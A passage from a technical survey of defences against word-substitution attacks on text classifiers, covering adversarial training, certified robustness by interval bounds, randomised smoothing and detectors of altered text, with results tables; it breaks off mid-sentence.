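FreeLB++ had the highest accuracy in five of the six combinations of attack and dataset, some of which used the TextBugger attack, and did not reduce clean accuracy. It did slightly worse than the original FreeLB against BERT-Attack on AG's News. The researchers developed FreeLB++ themselves and chose its number of steps on separate development data. Augmentation had an advantage over the other defences because it uses advance knowledge of the attack.

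Much of the poor performance of DNE and ASCC came from using different synonym lists from the attacker's. When the researchers let these defences use the attacker's list on AG's News, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. Many of the impressive results in earlier papers had depended on knowing the attacker's list. Outside a test, an attacker can use synonyms that aren't on the developer's list.

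### Faster training without a synonym list

Later work has tried to reduce the computation needed while still avoiding synonym lists. Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, noticed that shifts computed in one step and in several steps had the same sign in over 90% of their coordinates. Their method, FAT, therefore takes a single step. It also starts each search in the direction found for the same text in the previous pass, since that direction changes little between passes.

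With five steps per search, the older method needs six backward passes per text, five to find the shift and one to update the parameters, while FAT needs two. FAT can therefore make 30 passes over the training set in the time the older method takes to make 10. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 70.8% when FAT started from the previous shifts and 67.3% when it started from random ones.

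The same model did less well against GBDA, a gradient-based white-box attack. Its accuracy was 46.8% on IMDB and 26.5% on AG's News, while ordinary BERT scored 0.4% on both. FAT therefore provides real protection, but less against an attacker with full access to the model than the TextFooler figures suggest.

The size of FAT's lead over other defences is also uncertain, because Yang, Liu and He copied the competitors' results from an earlier paper. The strongest competitor was Flooding-X, which stops the training loss from falling to zero. In the copied results, Flooding-X raised accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB from 24.5% to 40.5%. When Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested it on SST-2, accuracy was 4.1%, lower than ordinary BERT's 6.3%.

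### Removing the direction that words share

The 2025 method of Wang, Xiao and colleagues, PuRE, uses neither altered texts nor shifted embeddings during training. It changes the list of numbers that BERT's last layer produces for each word piece. Put these lists in a matrix X, with one row per piece, and let v₁ be the direction that accounts for most of their combined length, known as the top principal component. PuRE replaces X with

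X − (X v₁) v₁ᵀ

which removes each row's component in that direction. For example, if a text has two pieces with the lists (3, 1) and (3, −1), v₁ is (1, 0) and the result is (0, 1) and (0, −1). PuRE then combines the rows into one list for the whole text, and the developer fine-tunes the model as usual. Wang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that spreading the representations more evenly leaves fewer directions in which a small change can push a text across the boundary between labels.

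The table shows results for FAT and PuRE. The two papers used different texts and attack settings, so the figures don't show which method is better.

| Method and texts | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after | Under TextFooler, before | Under TextFooler, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAT, IMDB | 95.0% | 95.0% | 24.5% | 70.8% |
| FAT, AG's News | 94.9% | 95.1% | 20.5% | 62.3% |
| PuRE, SST-2 | 92.1% | 90.9% | 6.3% | 30.4% |
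| PuRE, film-review sentences (MR) | 85.6% | 85.6% | 5.4% | 25.9% |
| PuRE, customer reviews | 92.3% | 88.8% | 4.0% | 37.2% |

Older defences did much worse than PuRE in the same tests, although PuRE's own results look modest. On SST-2, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 10.8% with FreeLB and 10.9% with DNE, far below the scores for those defences in the 2021 comparison. The texts in these tests were short, and the attacks used their default settings instead of the 2021 limits.

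PuRE computes v₁ with a randomised method, which may disrupt an attacker's search by adding noise to the classifier's confidence scores. The main tests used TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, but no adaptive attack, such as one that averages scores over several queries.

PuRE helped Qwen2.5, a newer language model that the researchers fine-tuned as a classifier, much less. On SST-2, accuracy rose only from 5.7% to 9.1% under TextFooler and stayed at 16.9% under PWWS. Removing the top three directions instead of one raised these figures to 13.2% and 21.9%. Removing five added at most two more points and cut clean accuracy to 87.6%, from 93.5% without PuRE. Wang, Xiao and colleagues think larger generative models spread the effect of a substitution over several directions, so a defence that works for BERT may need substantial changes to help the models now replacing it.

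## Proving robustness by bounding the network's output

A classifier that survives an attack may still fail against a better one, and long texts have too many allowed versions to test them all. The median IMDB review has about 10³¹ versions under the synonym lists of Jia and colleagues, and a computer testing a billion per second would need around 300 trillion years to check them.

A developer can calculate a range that is certain to contain the classifier's score for every version of a text that the allowed substitutions can produce. If the whole range lies on the correct side of the boundary between labels, no allowed substitution can change the label. Researchers call such a proof a certificate, and certified accuracy is the share of test texts that have one. Interval bound propagation, which earlier work had applied to images, calculates the range one network layer at a time.

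### From synonyms to a range of scores

The calculation starts with the embeddings. For each position i in the text and each coordinate j of the embedding, the program finds the lowest and highest values among the allowed words:

ℓᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in S(x, i)

where φ(w) is the embedding of the word w and S(x, i) is again the candidate set. These limits define a box that contains every candidate, along with many points that correspond to no word.

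Each later operation turns limits on its inputs into limits on its output:

- For a weighted sum a · z + b, let m be the midpoints of the input ranges and r their half-widths. The output lies between a · m + b − |a| · r and a · m + b + |a| · r, where |a| is the list of weights with any minus signs removed.
- For a function that never decreases, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the program applies the function to both limits.
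- For a product of two varying numbers, it multiplies the limits in all four combinations and keeps the lowest and highest results. If one number lies between −1 and 2 and the other between 3 and 4, the product lies between −4 and 8.
- For softmax, which turns a list of scores into shares that add up to one, the share of item c is highest when its own score is at the upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits: exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σⱼ≠c exp(ℓⱼ)). Swapping the upper and lower limits gives the lowest share.

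Jia and colleagues derived the rules for products and softmax, which LSTMs and attention need. The program certifies the text if the lowest possible score of the correct label is higher than the highest possible score of every other label.

Certifying a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews took five seconds, while running the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

### A worked example

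Suppose a text consists of one word, which has one synonym. Their embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the classifier labels the text positive if the score x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is above zero. Both words score 0.5, so the classifier is robust on this text.

Each coordinate ranges from 0 to 1, so the box is a square. Scores in the box range from −0.5 at (0, 0) to 1.5 at (1, 1). Because some of these scores are negative, the method can't certify the text, even though no allowed word scores below 0.5.

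The box is too large because it treats the two coordinates as independent, but in the real embeddings one is 0 whenever the other is 1. This matters less if the classifier has a wide margin. For instance, with a score of x₁ + x₂ + 0.2, the range would be 0.2 to 2.2 and the text would be certified.

Changing the embeddings can also narrow the range. Suppose the network converts each embedding to (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) before the program draws the box. The two words become (1, 1) and (1, −1). The original score equals the first coordinate minus 0.5, and that coordinate is 1 for both words, so the lower and upper bounds are both 0.5.

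Jia and colleagues added a trainable layer for this kind of conversion. When they left it out, or computed the box before applying the layer, they could not train a convolutional network to a certified accuracy above 52.2% on their development set.

### Training with the bounds, and the 2019 results

Ordinary training does nothing to keep the ranges narrow, so a network usually needs special training before the method can certify much. Jia and colleagues minimise

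Σ [(1 − κ) L(x) + κ L̄(x)]

over the training texts, where L(x) is the loss on the original text and L̄(x) is the highest loss that the calculated ranges allow. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Unlike the loss that adversarial training uses, L̄ can overestimate the true worst-case loss but never underestimates it.

Starting with full-sized boxes made training harder and lowered the convolutional network's certified accuracy by five points. The researchers therefore started with each box shrunk towards the original word and enlarged it gradually during training. One pass over the data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

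The table shows their results on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Augmentation added four randomly altered versions of each training review.

| Network | Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Convolutional | Augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Convolutional | Bound-based | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM | Ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| LSTM | Augmentation | 33.0% | 0.0% |
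| LSTM | Bound-based | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the last two columns. For the convolutional network with bound-based training, the two figures are less than a percentage point apart. With augmentation, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. The LSTM did worse, probably because it processes a review word by word and the ranges can widen at each step.

Obtaining the guarantee lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%, about 11 points below BERT's accuracy on IMDB. The network labelled only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider did not improve this. Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds or better optimisation might help.

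The network had low confidence in its original predictions for most of the reviews that the attack could still flip. It had given the correct label a probability above 70% in only 14% of these cases, compared with 92% for the ordinary network.

### A different starting shape

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) develops a similar method for attackers who may change only a few words. A box around all the candidates would also cover texts in which every word has changed, which such an attacker cannot produce.

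One method takes the convex hull of the embeddings of the original text and of every version that a single synonym swap can produce. To allow up to δ swaps, it stretches this shape away from the original text's embedding by a factor of δ. The stretched shape contains the embedding of every text that up to δ swaps can produce, along with many points that match no text.

For the first layer, the program calculates the output at each corner of the shape and takes the lowest and highest values. From the second layer onwards, it uses ordinary boxes. In the worked example, the corners are the two real embeddings, and both score 0.5, so this method would certify the text.

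Huang and colleagues tested synonym substitutions on film-review sentences from SST, and typing errors on both SST and AG's News. Some texts were short enough to check every altered version. For example, "you 've seen them a million times ." has 2,951 versions with up to three typing errors, if each error replaces a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. These checks revealed weaknesses in adversarially trained networks that attacks had not found. Training with the bounds greatly increased certified accuracy and had little effect on clean accuracy, but the networks were shallow. The researchers described scaling verification to large models as an open challenge.

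### Why the ranges become too wide for BERT

Each layer puts a new box around the results of the one before, so the excess width builds up. Suppose a layer only treats two numbers as the coordinates of a point and rotates that point by 45 degrees. Rotation doesn't change the size of the set of possible points, but a box drawn around a square rotated by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square. The smaller BERT has 12 layers, and after 12 such rotations the calculated range is 64 times as wide as the true one.

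Real layers add other sources of error. BERT's attention determines how much the numbers for one word depend on those for each of the others. It gives every word two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and scores a pair of words by multiplying one word's query by the other's key, entry by entry, and adding up the products. If both words can change, both factors in every product vary, and the interval rule combines their extremes even if no pair of real words produces them together.

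Normalisation, which rescales each word's numbers by their spread, also makes the output harder to bound. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) calculates the effect for GPT-2 small, a language model that represents each word piece as a vector of 768 numbers. If a vector can move a fixed total distance in any direction, the variance computed during normalisation has a component that grows with the square of that distance. Bounding each number separately overestimates this component by a factor of 767, because it assumes that every number can change by the full distance at once.

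Training with the bounds made the ranges narrow enough to prove robustness in small networks, but it lowered their clean accuracy. In BERT, the same training would have to change 110 million pre-trained parameters, and the accuracy loss in much smaller networks suggests that this could undo some of the pre-training.

### Tighter proofs for attention

Newer methods track more of how quantities depend on each other. Linear bound propagation, for example, bounds each quantity with linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers, so opposite effects can cancel. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, while linear bounds give exactly 0.

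Products remain difficult because they are not linear. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) improves the bounds for the products in attention. Suppose q and k both lie between 0 and 1. Their product is at most q and at most k, so either can serve as an upper bound. An earlier method, CrownBaF, always makes the same choice, equivalent here to using q. When q is 1 and k is 0, that gives an upper bound of 1, although the product is 0.

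Using the smaller of q and k would be more accurate, but the number of cases to track would grow exponentially from layer to layer. The new method, BuFFeT, uses the blend

(1 − α) q + α k

with a separate α between 0 and 1 for each bound. Every such α gives a valid limit, so the program can adjust them by gradient descent until the proof succeeds, without any risk of certifying something false.

The optimised version certified regions up to 3.6 times as large as CrownBaF's on six-layer networks, and up to about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT, a compressed BERT with four layers. The search took an average of 281 seconds per task for TinyBERT on SST, compared with 4.3 seconds for CrownBaF.

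These proofs are still far from covering synonym attacks on whole reviews. In each task, only one word changed, and its embedding could move anywhere within a certain distance of the original. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a region may contain few meaningful words. The six-layer networks also used a simplified normalisation that leaves out the variance, the quantity for which Ataei found such loose bounds.

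### Why a list can be easier than a box

Ataei also proved that lists of synonyms are easier to handle than boxes for a single attention head, one of several units in a layer that each calculate their own attention scores. A program can find the head's worst-case output exactly and quickly if each word must come from a list, but the problem is NP-hard if two words can move anywhere within boxes, so no efficient method is known that works in every case.

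To see why, take one direction in which to measure the head's output. The output is then a weighted average,

Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) hⱼ / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where sⱼ is the attention score of word j and hⱼ is the value it contributes. Fix the query word, the one for which the head is gathering information. The output can reach a level λ if some choice of the other words makes

Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) ≥ 0.

Each term now depends on only one word, so the program can pick the best candidate for each word separately. It searches for the highest λ that satisfies the condition and repeats this for every candidate of the query word. For a review with 33 replaceable words and nine choices for each, this requires computing about 2,700 attention scores instead of checking 10³¹ versions of the review.

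This shortcut applies only to a head that takes the words directly as input. After the first layer, the numbers at each position depend on all the words in the text, so they no longer come from a short list.

For word vectors that can move continuously, Ataei developed an approximate method and tested it on every attention head of GPT-2 small. It gave tighter bounds than linear bound propagation on all 144 heads, typically by a factor of four to twenty. But with about a dozen words of context, one calculation for one head took a median of 382 seconds.

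### Limiting how fast the output can change

Another approach limits the network's sensitivity to its inputs. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, define a growth bound matrix M, in which the entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the derivative of output i with respect to input j, ignoring its sign, at every possible input. If a substitution changes the inputs by δ, then

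|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

where Fᵢ is the network's i-th output. If this limit is smaller than the margin between the labels, the label can't change.

In the worked example, both derivatives are 1 and the swap changes each coordinate by 1, so the inequality limits the change in the score to at most 2. That puts the score between −1.5 and 2.5, an even wider range than the box gave.

Bouri and Saoud use the matrix mainly in training. They add the sum of its entries to the loss, which penalises networks that react strongly to small changes. With this method, a training pass over IMDB took 25 seconds for a bidirectional LSTM, compared with nearly five minutes with interval bound propagation.

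The convolutional network kept a clean accuracy of 90.2% on IMDB, compared with 81.7% for interval bound propagation. Under PWWS and the genetic attack, the two methods differed by less than a percentage point, which is within random error for 1,000 reviews. Under PSO, the new method had an accuracy of 84.3%, compared with 75.9% for interval bound propagation.

The paper calls the 84.3% "certified robust accuracy", but it is accuracy measured under attack. The evaluation doesn't measure how often the inequality proves that a review's label can't change, so the certified accuracy could be much lower.

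For the LSTM, the researchers calculated the matrix only for the last step in each reading direction. A proof for a whole review would have to follow each word's effect through every later step. In the BERT test, a smaller network that used a frozen BERT as its embedding layer kept 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler. The matrix limits how the smaller network responds to BERT's output, but it doesn't limit how much replacing a word changes that output.

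### Adding a limit on curvature

A network's sensitivity can itself vary from one input to another. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, therefore also limit the second derivatives, which measure curvature. Their tensor T, a table with three indices, has an entry Tᵢⱼₖ for each output i and each pair of inputs j and k. The new inequality is

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|.

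The paper says that this gives tighter guarantees, but the inequality is looser than the one from 2025 because the first sum is a valid bound by itself and the second can only add to it. Curvature would help if the first sum used the derivatives at the original text instead of their maximum over all inputs.

Take F(x) = x² for x between −1 and 1, and move from 0 to 0.1. The output changes by 0.01. The derivative is never larger than 2, so the 2025 inequality bounds the change by 0.2. The second derivative is 2, so the 2026 inequality bounds it by 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.21. Using the actual derivative at the starting point, which is 0, would lower the 2026 bound to 0.01.

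Penalising curvature could still make a network more robust in practice. The reported gains are large. On Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions on ten topics, a convolutional network's accuracy under the PSO attack rose from 67.3% to 90.7%. The paper again calls this certified accuracy, although it comes from an attack. The 90.7% is higher than the network's clean accuracy of 63.3% because Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the network had first labelled correctly.

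The 2025 figures appear to cover all the sampled texts. The last column of the table shows the 2026 figures multiplied by clean accuracy, to put the two methods on the same scale.

| Network and texts | 2025 method, clean | 2025 method, under PSO | S-GBT, clean | S-GBT, under PSO, as reported | S-GBT, under PSO, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 90.2% | 84.3% | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
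| LSTM, IMDB | 89.6% | 84.3% | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Convolutional, Yahoo! | 72.8% | 67.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| LSTM, Yahoo! | 73.0% | 68.6% | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

On this scale, S-GBT does worse than the 2025 method in all four cases, as it does under PWWS and the genetic attack. Both papers derive bounds for LSTMs and convolutional networks, and the 2025 paper also covers S4, a newer type of network for sequences. Neither paper derives bounds for a transformer.

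### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to one network, one text and one synonym list. Jia and colleagues based their lists on the near neighbours that the genetic attack uses, so their 74.2% figure does not cover an attacker who uses WordNet, rearranges the sentence or adds a word. Bouri and Saoud object that most certified defences unrealistically assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms.

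The same limit applies to ordinary writers. If a writer changes five words and each replacement has an 80% chance of being listed, the chance that the certificate covers the new text is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An unlisted word is also safe if its embedding lies inside the box, but this is probably rare when embeddings have many coordinates.

A certificate proves that the classifier's label stays the same under every allowed substitution, but that label can still be wrong. Certified accuracy counts only the test texts whose labels are both certified and correct, which is possible because the correct labels are known. When the classifier is in use, the correct labels are unknown, so users can't tell from a certificate whether a label is right.

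Rounding errors can also undermine a proof. In a preliminary run, Ataei found that in 230 of 60,154 cases the optimisation software returned an upper limit below a value that the head could reach. The errors were tiny, and allowing for them in the calculation removed the problem.

A longer synonym list makes a certificate cover more attacks, but it also adds words with different meanings, so the classifier has to ignore differences that matter. Moving from one neighbour to the next can quickly change the meaning. Jia and colleagues found that even with at most eight neighbours per word, chains of neighbours joined 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

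## Voting over altered copies and detecting altered text

Interval bounds become too wide for BERT because the program has to carry them through every layer. Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and outputs the most common label. Any guarantee depends on how it alters the copies, not on the network's internals, so the network can be any size. Detectors instead try to recognise altered texts so that the program can reject them or pass them to a person.

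### A vote over random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applies smoothing to synonym substitution. Like the defence by Hauser and colleagues, it takes a vote over altered copies of the text, but it also provides a proof of robustness.

For each word x, SAFER has a list S(x) of synonyms that an attacker may use and a list P(x) of up to 100 words for its own replacements. It makes each copy of a text by replacing every word x with a random choice from P(x), which includes x itself. Let g(c) be the share of copies that the network labels c.

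If an attacker swaps x for a synonym x′, the program draws from P(x′) instead of P(x). The more these two lists overlap, the less the vote can change. For the word at position i, SAFER finds the synonym with the smallest overlap:

oᵢ = min |P(xᵢ) ∩ P(x′)| / |P(xᵢ)|, over all x′ in S(xᵢ).

The largest possible shift in any label's share of the vote is then

q = 1 − o₁ · o₂ · … · oₙ.

An attack might lower the correct label's share by q and raise the runner-up's by the same amount. SAFER therefore certifies the text if

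g(y) − g(b) > 2q

where y is the correct label and b is the runner-up.

In this example with invented figures, the hotel review is "The staff were friendly and the room was spotless", and only "friendly" and "spotless" have synonyms. The worst synonym for "friendly" shares 95 of its 100 replacement words with it, and the worst one for "spotless" shares 90. Therefore 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of the copies of the original could equally well be copies of the altered review. Only the votes of the other 14.5%, which is q, can change. If 80% of the copies are classified as positive and 20% as negative, the worst attack leaves 65.5% positive, and SAFER certifies the review. If the vote is 60% to 40%, the margin of 0.20 is less than 2q, or 0.29, and the proof fails.

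Longer texts need much more overlap. With 33 replaceable words, the overlap must be about 98% for every word, even if all the copies agree. Ye and colleagues achieve this by linking words through chains of synonyms. If a linked group has at most 100 words, every word in it uses the whole group as its P list. The overlap is then 100%, so swaps within the group can't change the vote.

Larger lists strengthen the guarantee but fill the copies with less suitable words. With a convolutional network on IMDB, lists of up to 20 words gave 88.5% clean accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy. Lists of up to 100 words gave 88.1% and 81.2%, and lists of up to 1,000 words gave 67.5% and 65.1%.

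### How much accuracy the guarantee costs

SAFER certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews with BERT, a model that interval bounds could not handle. Ordinary BERT's clean accuracy was 91%. Since certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, smoothing lowered BERT's clean accuracy by less than four points. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, SAFER certified only 24.9% with a convolutional network, compared with 14.0% for interval bounds.

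SAFER's certified accuracy depends heavily on the synonym list. When Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested it with the more complicated list by Jia and colleagues in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, its certified accuracy on IMDB was only 69.2%. They also report that SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as they added randomness to gain robustness. These clean accuracy figures are probably for Yelp, since ordinary BERT scores only about 92% on IMDB.

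Zhao and colleagues blame the way SAFER connects words, which groups many unrelated words together. Chains of synonyms in Jia and colleagues' list link even "good" and "bad", so a vote over such replacements can lose the sentiment of a review. A developer who wants to cover more synonyms may therefore have to accept a much less accurate classifier.

### Hiding words instead of replacing them

SAFER's proof covers only the synonyms on its list. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, removed the need for a list. Their method, RanMASK, hides a random share of the words in each copy and takes a vote. An attacker can replace a few words with anything, including misspellings, but most copies will hide some or all of them. BERT suits this method because it learned to fill in hidden words during pre-training.

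Suppose a text has h words, each copy keeps k of them, and the attacker changes d. The chance that a copy keeps at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. RanMASK certifies the text if

p − βΔ > 0.5

where p is the share of copies of the original text with the correct label, and β is that share among copies that keep at least one of the attacked positions.

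If 90% of a 40-word news item is hidden, each copy keeps four words. If the attacker changes five words, Δ is about 0.43. Setting β to 1, its highest possible value, gives a strict guarantee if at least 92.7% of the copies have the correct label. Zeng and colleagues instead estimate β as roughly equal to p, which lowers the requirement to 87.3%.

This estimate weakens the proof because it averages over randomly chosen positions, whereas an attacker will choose the words that matter most. Copies of the original that keep those words are probably more likely than average to get the correct label, so the true β may be higher than p. RanMASK's published certificates are therefore less secure than SAFER's, even though they cover more kinds of replacement.

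The table shows results for RoBERTa. The last column gives the largest number of changed words for which RanMASK certified at least half of the texts.

| Texts | Words hidden | Clean accuracy | Changed words covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| AG's News | 70% | 94.5% | 2 |
| AG's News | 90% | 91.1% | 5 |
| AG's News | 95% | 85.8% | 5 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 30% | 92.4% | 1 |
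| Film reviews (SST-2) | 80% | 81.4% | 2 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90% | 49.6% | None |

Masking works better for classifying news by topic than for classifying sentiment. A news item usually contains several words that reveal its topic, while a film review may contain only one word, such as "love", that reveals its sentiment. If RanMASK hides more than half of the words, most copies of such a review lose that word. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same kind of masking to search ranking, to keep altered documents from rising in the results.

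### Adding noise to numbers

Zhao and colleagues' own method, CISS, adds noise to a list of numbers that represents the text instead of changing its words. A small network first turns the text into this list. Interval bounds, which stay fairly narrow in a shallow network, give the greatest distance D that any allowed substitution can move it. The program then adds random noise with standard deviation σ many times, passes each noisy list to BERT, and takes a vote. With two labels, the result is certain to stay the same if

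D ≤ σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the share of votes for the winning label and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1, a 90% vote covers distances up to 1.28 and a 99% vote covers distances up to 2.33.

The method has a causal motivation. Professional reviewers, for example, may use more jargon and also be harsher, so a classifier can learn to treat jargon as a sign of a negative review. An attacker could then add jargon to a positive review to make the classifier label it negative. Zhao and colleagues argue that averaging over noise removes the influence of such features. The guarantee depends only on the noise and the distance, not on this argument.

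CISS certified 76.5% of IMDB reviews and 90.6% of Yelp reviews with Jia and colleagues' synonym list, compared with 69.2% and 80.6% for SAFER. But CISS requires special training and extra layers in front of BERT, so a developer can't simply add it to a finished classifier.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extended smoothing to other edits by giving each its own kind of randomness:

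- for synonyms, random replacements that favour the closest ones
- for reordering, random shuffling
- for insertion, shuffling plus noise added to the embeddings
- for deletion, shuffling plus random removal of words.

With BERT and the lowest noise level, Text-CRS certified 89.6% of 500 IMDB reviews against synonym substitution, 92.2% against reordering, 90.8% against insertion and 91.4% against deletion. Ordinary BERT's accuracy on unaltered text was 91.5%. The certified figures appear to include every certificate, however small the changes it covers, and certified accuracy falls when certificates must cover larger changes.

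In the same tests, which used SAFER's synonym list, SAFER certified 86.4% of the IMDB reviews and CISS certified 84.8%. CISS certified more than SAFER in Zhao and colleagues' results, so neither method is better for every synonym list.

Text-CRS's headline improvement of 64% over earlier methods is also misleading. That figure is an average over five attacks, with the earlier methods scored as zero on the four they weren't designed to certify. On TextFooler, the only one of the five that substitutes synonyms, the average was 88.0% for Text-CRS and 86.5% for SAFER.

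### Many calls and a small chance of error

No program can classify every possible copy, so all these methods estimate the vote from a sample. The resulting guarantee is statistical.

| Method | Copies used to certify one text | Allowed chance of a false certificate |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 5,000 | 1% |
| RanMASK | 5,000 | 5% |
| CISS | 30,000 | 0.1% |
| Text-CRS | 100,000 | 0.1% |

SAFER requires a wider margin to allow for sampling error. With two labels and 5,000 copies, the measured margin must exceed 2q by 0.046, which raises the requirement in the hotel example from 0.29 to about 0.34.

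The guarantee also applies only to the vote over all possible copies. An attack on a certified text could leave the correct label with just over 50% of that vote, and a small sample of copies might then give the wrong label.

A developer who wants a label but no certificate can use fewer copies. Zeng and colleagues used 100 when they tested RanMASK against attacks. With 100 copies per message, a service that labels 100,000 messages a day would need ten million model calls a day. This is a serious obstacle for large language models. The tests of all four methods used BERT, RoBERTa or smaller networks.

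### When voting hides the scores

When nearly every copy gets the same label, one swap barely changes the vote. This can mislead TextFooler in the same way as the extreme confidence that Raina and colleagues studied. Zeng and colleagues tested this by replacing the vote with an average of the network's scores, which gives the attack more information. The table shows BERT's accuracy on AG's News under TextFooler.

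| Defence | With votes | With averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 78.6% | 26.1% |
| RanMASK, 90% hidden | 51.9% | 47.3% |
| RanMASK, 5% hidden | 68.6% | 13.2% |

Ordinary BERT's accuracy was 5.6%. Hiding 5% of the words seems to work better than hiding 90% when the attacker sees votes, but much worse when the attacker sees averaged scores. Zeng and colleagues recommend voting in practice and averaged scores for research on whether a defence works.

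Using only a few copies can also disrupt an attack, because the scores then change at random. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that a model using random masking resisted attacks best with a single copy, which suggests that much of its robustness came from this randomness.

An attacker who knows about the vote could use a label-only attack, average many queries, or develop the attack on a similar model with visible scores. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports that another attack, MAYA, reduced RanMASK's accuracy on AG's News to 19.8%. A valid certificate still holds against all these attacks, as long as they make only the changes it covers.

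### Detecting rare words and unusual texts

Detectors check text for traces of an attack. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues found that attacks replace common words with rarer ones, so their detector replaces rare words with more common words of similar meaning and classifies the text again. If the confidence in the original label falls by more than a set amount, the detector flags the text. In the altered film review quoted earlier, for instance, it might change "odoriferous" back to "sweet". The detector's F1 score reached 91.4% with RoBERTa.

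Density-based detectors measure how unusual a text's internal representation is. One common version calculates the average representation μ of the training texts with a given label and a matrix Σ that describes how they vary. The distance of a new representation z from the average is

√((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

Suppose ordinary texts have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A text two units from the average is one standard deviation away in the first direction, which is normal, but four away in the second, which is suspicious. Chiang and Lee found that adversarial texts looked normal until about the tenth of BERT's twelve layers, so the choice of layer matters.

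### Testing how stable a text is

Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, base their detector on the idea that altered texts are less stable. GPS uses the gradient to find the 20 most important words, hides them one at a time, and measures how far the text's representation moves:

sₖ = 1 − cosine(e, eₖ)

where e represents the full text and eₖ the text without word k. A small network then examines these movements and the words' importance scores, in the order of the text, and decides whether someone has altered it.

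The average movement was 0.028 for altered texts and 0.014 for originals. The ratio was almost the same when Tuck and Verma hid random words, so altered texts seem to be less stable throughout, not just at the replaced words. Choosing important words to hide still improved detection.

The table shows the share of texts that GPS and Sharp each correctly identified as altered or unaltered. Sharp is an earlier detector that measures how much small shifts in the embeddings can raise the classifier's loss.

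| Texts and classifier | TextFooler, GPS | TextFooler, Sharp | BERT-Attack, GPS | BERT-Attack, Sharp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, RoBERTa | 88.7% | 87.4% | 84.5% | 83.7% |
| AG's News, DeBERTa | 88.4% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 78.6% |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 91.9% | 88.8% | 84.5% | 87.3% |
| IMDB, DeBERTa | 85.9% | 80.0% | 75.5% | 79.7% |
| Yelp, RoBERTa | 89.9% | 91.2% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| Yelp, DeBERTa | 91.7% | 91.1% | 87.0% | 90.5% |

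The paper's claim of over 85% accuracy is true on average, but GPS fell short of it in five of the six BERT-Attack tests. GPS also needs the classifier's gradients, which commercial language models do not normally provide. Tuck and Verma suggest that a substitute model could supply them.

GPS usually worked on attacks that it had not been trained on. After training on TextFooler, it had an F1 score of 0.839 on BERT-Attack, and the reverse test gave 0.875. But after training on DeepWordBug, which misspells words, it scored only 0.649 on BERT-Attack, below the 0.667 that flagging every text would score if half of the test texts were altered.

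### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows about the frequency detector can limit replacements to common words. This would make the attack harder, but crowd workers fooled a classifier with more familiar words than automated attacks use.

Density and stability detectors may work partly because most attacks stop close to the boundary between labels. An attacker could keep replacing words until the classifier gave the wrong label a high probability. An attacker who could query the detector could also reject any swap that made detection more likely. Tuck and Verma did not test GPS against attacks designed to evade it, so its detection rates apply only to attackers who don't try to evade it.

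### When altered texts are rare

In these tests, about half of the texts were altered. In ordinary use the share may be far smaller, and false alarms then matter much more. If a share π of all texts is altered, the detector flags a share t of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share of flags that are correct is

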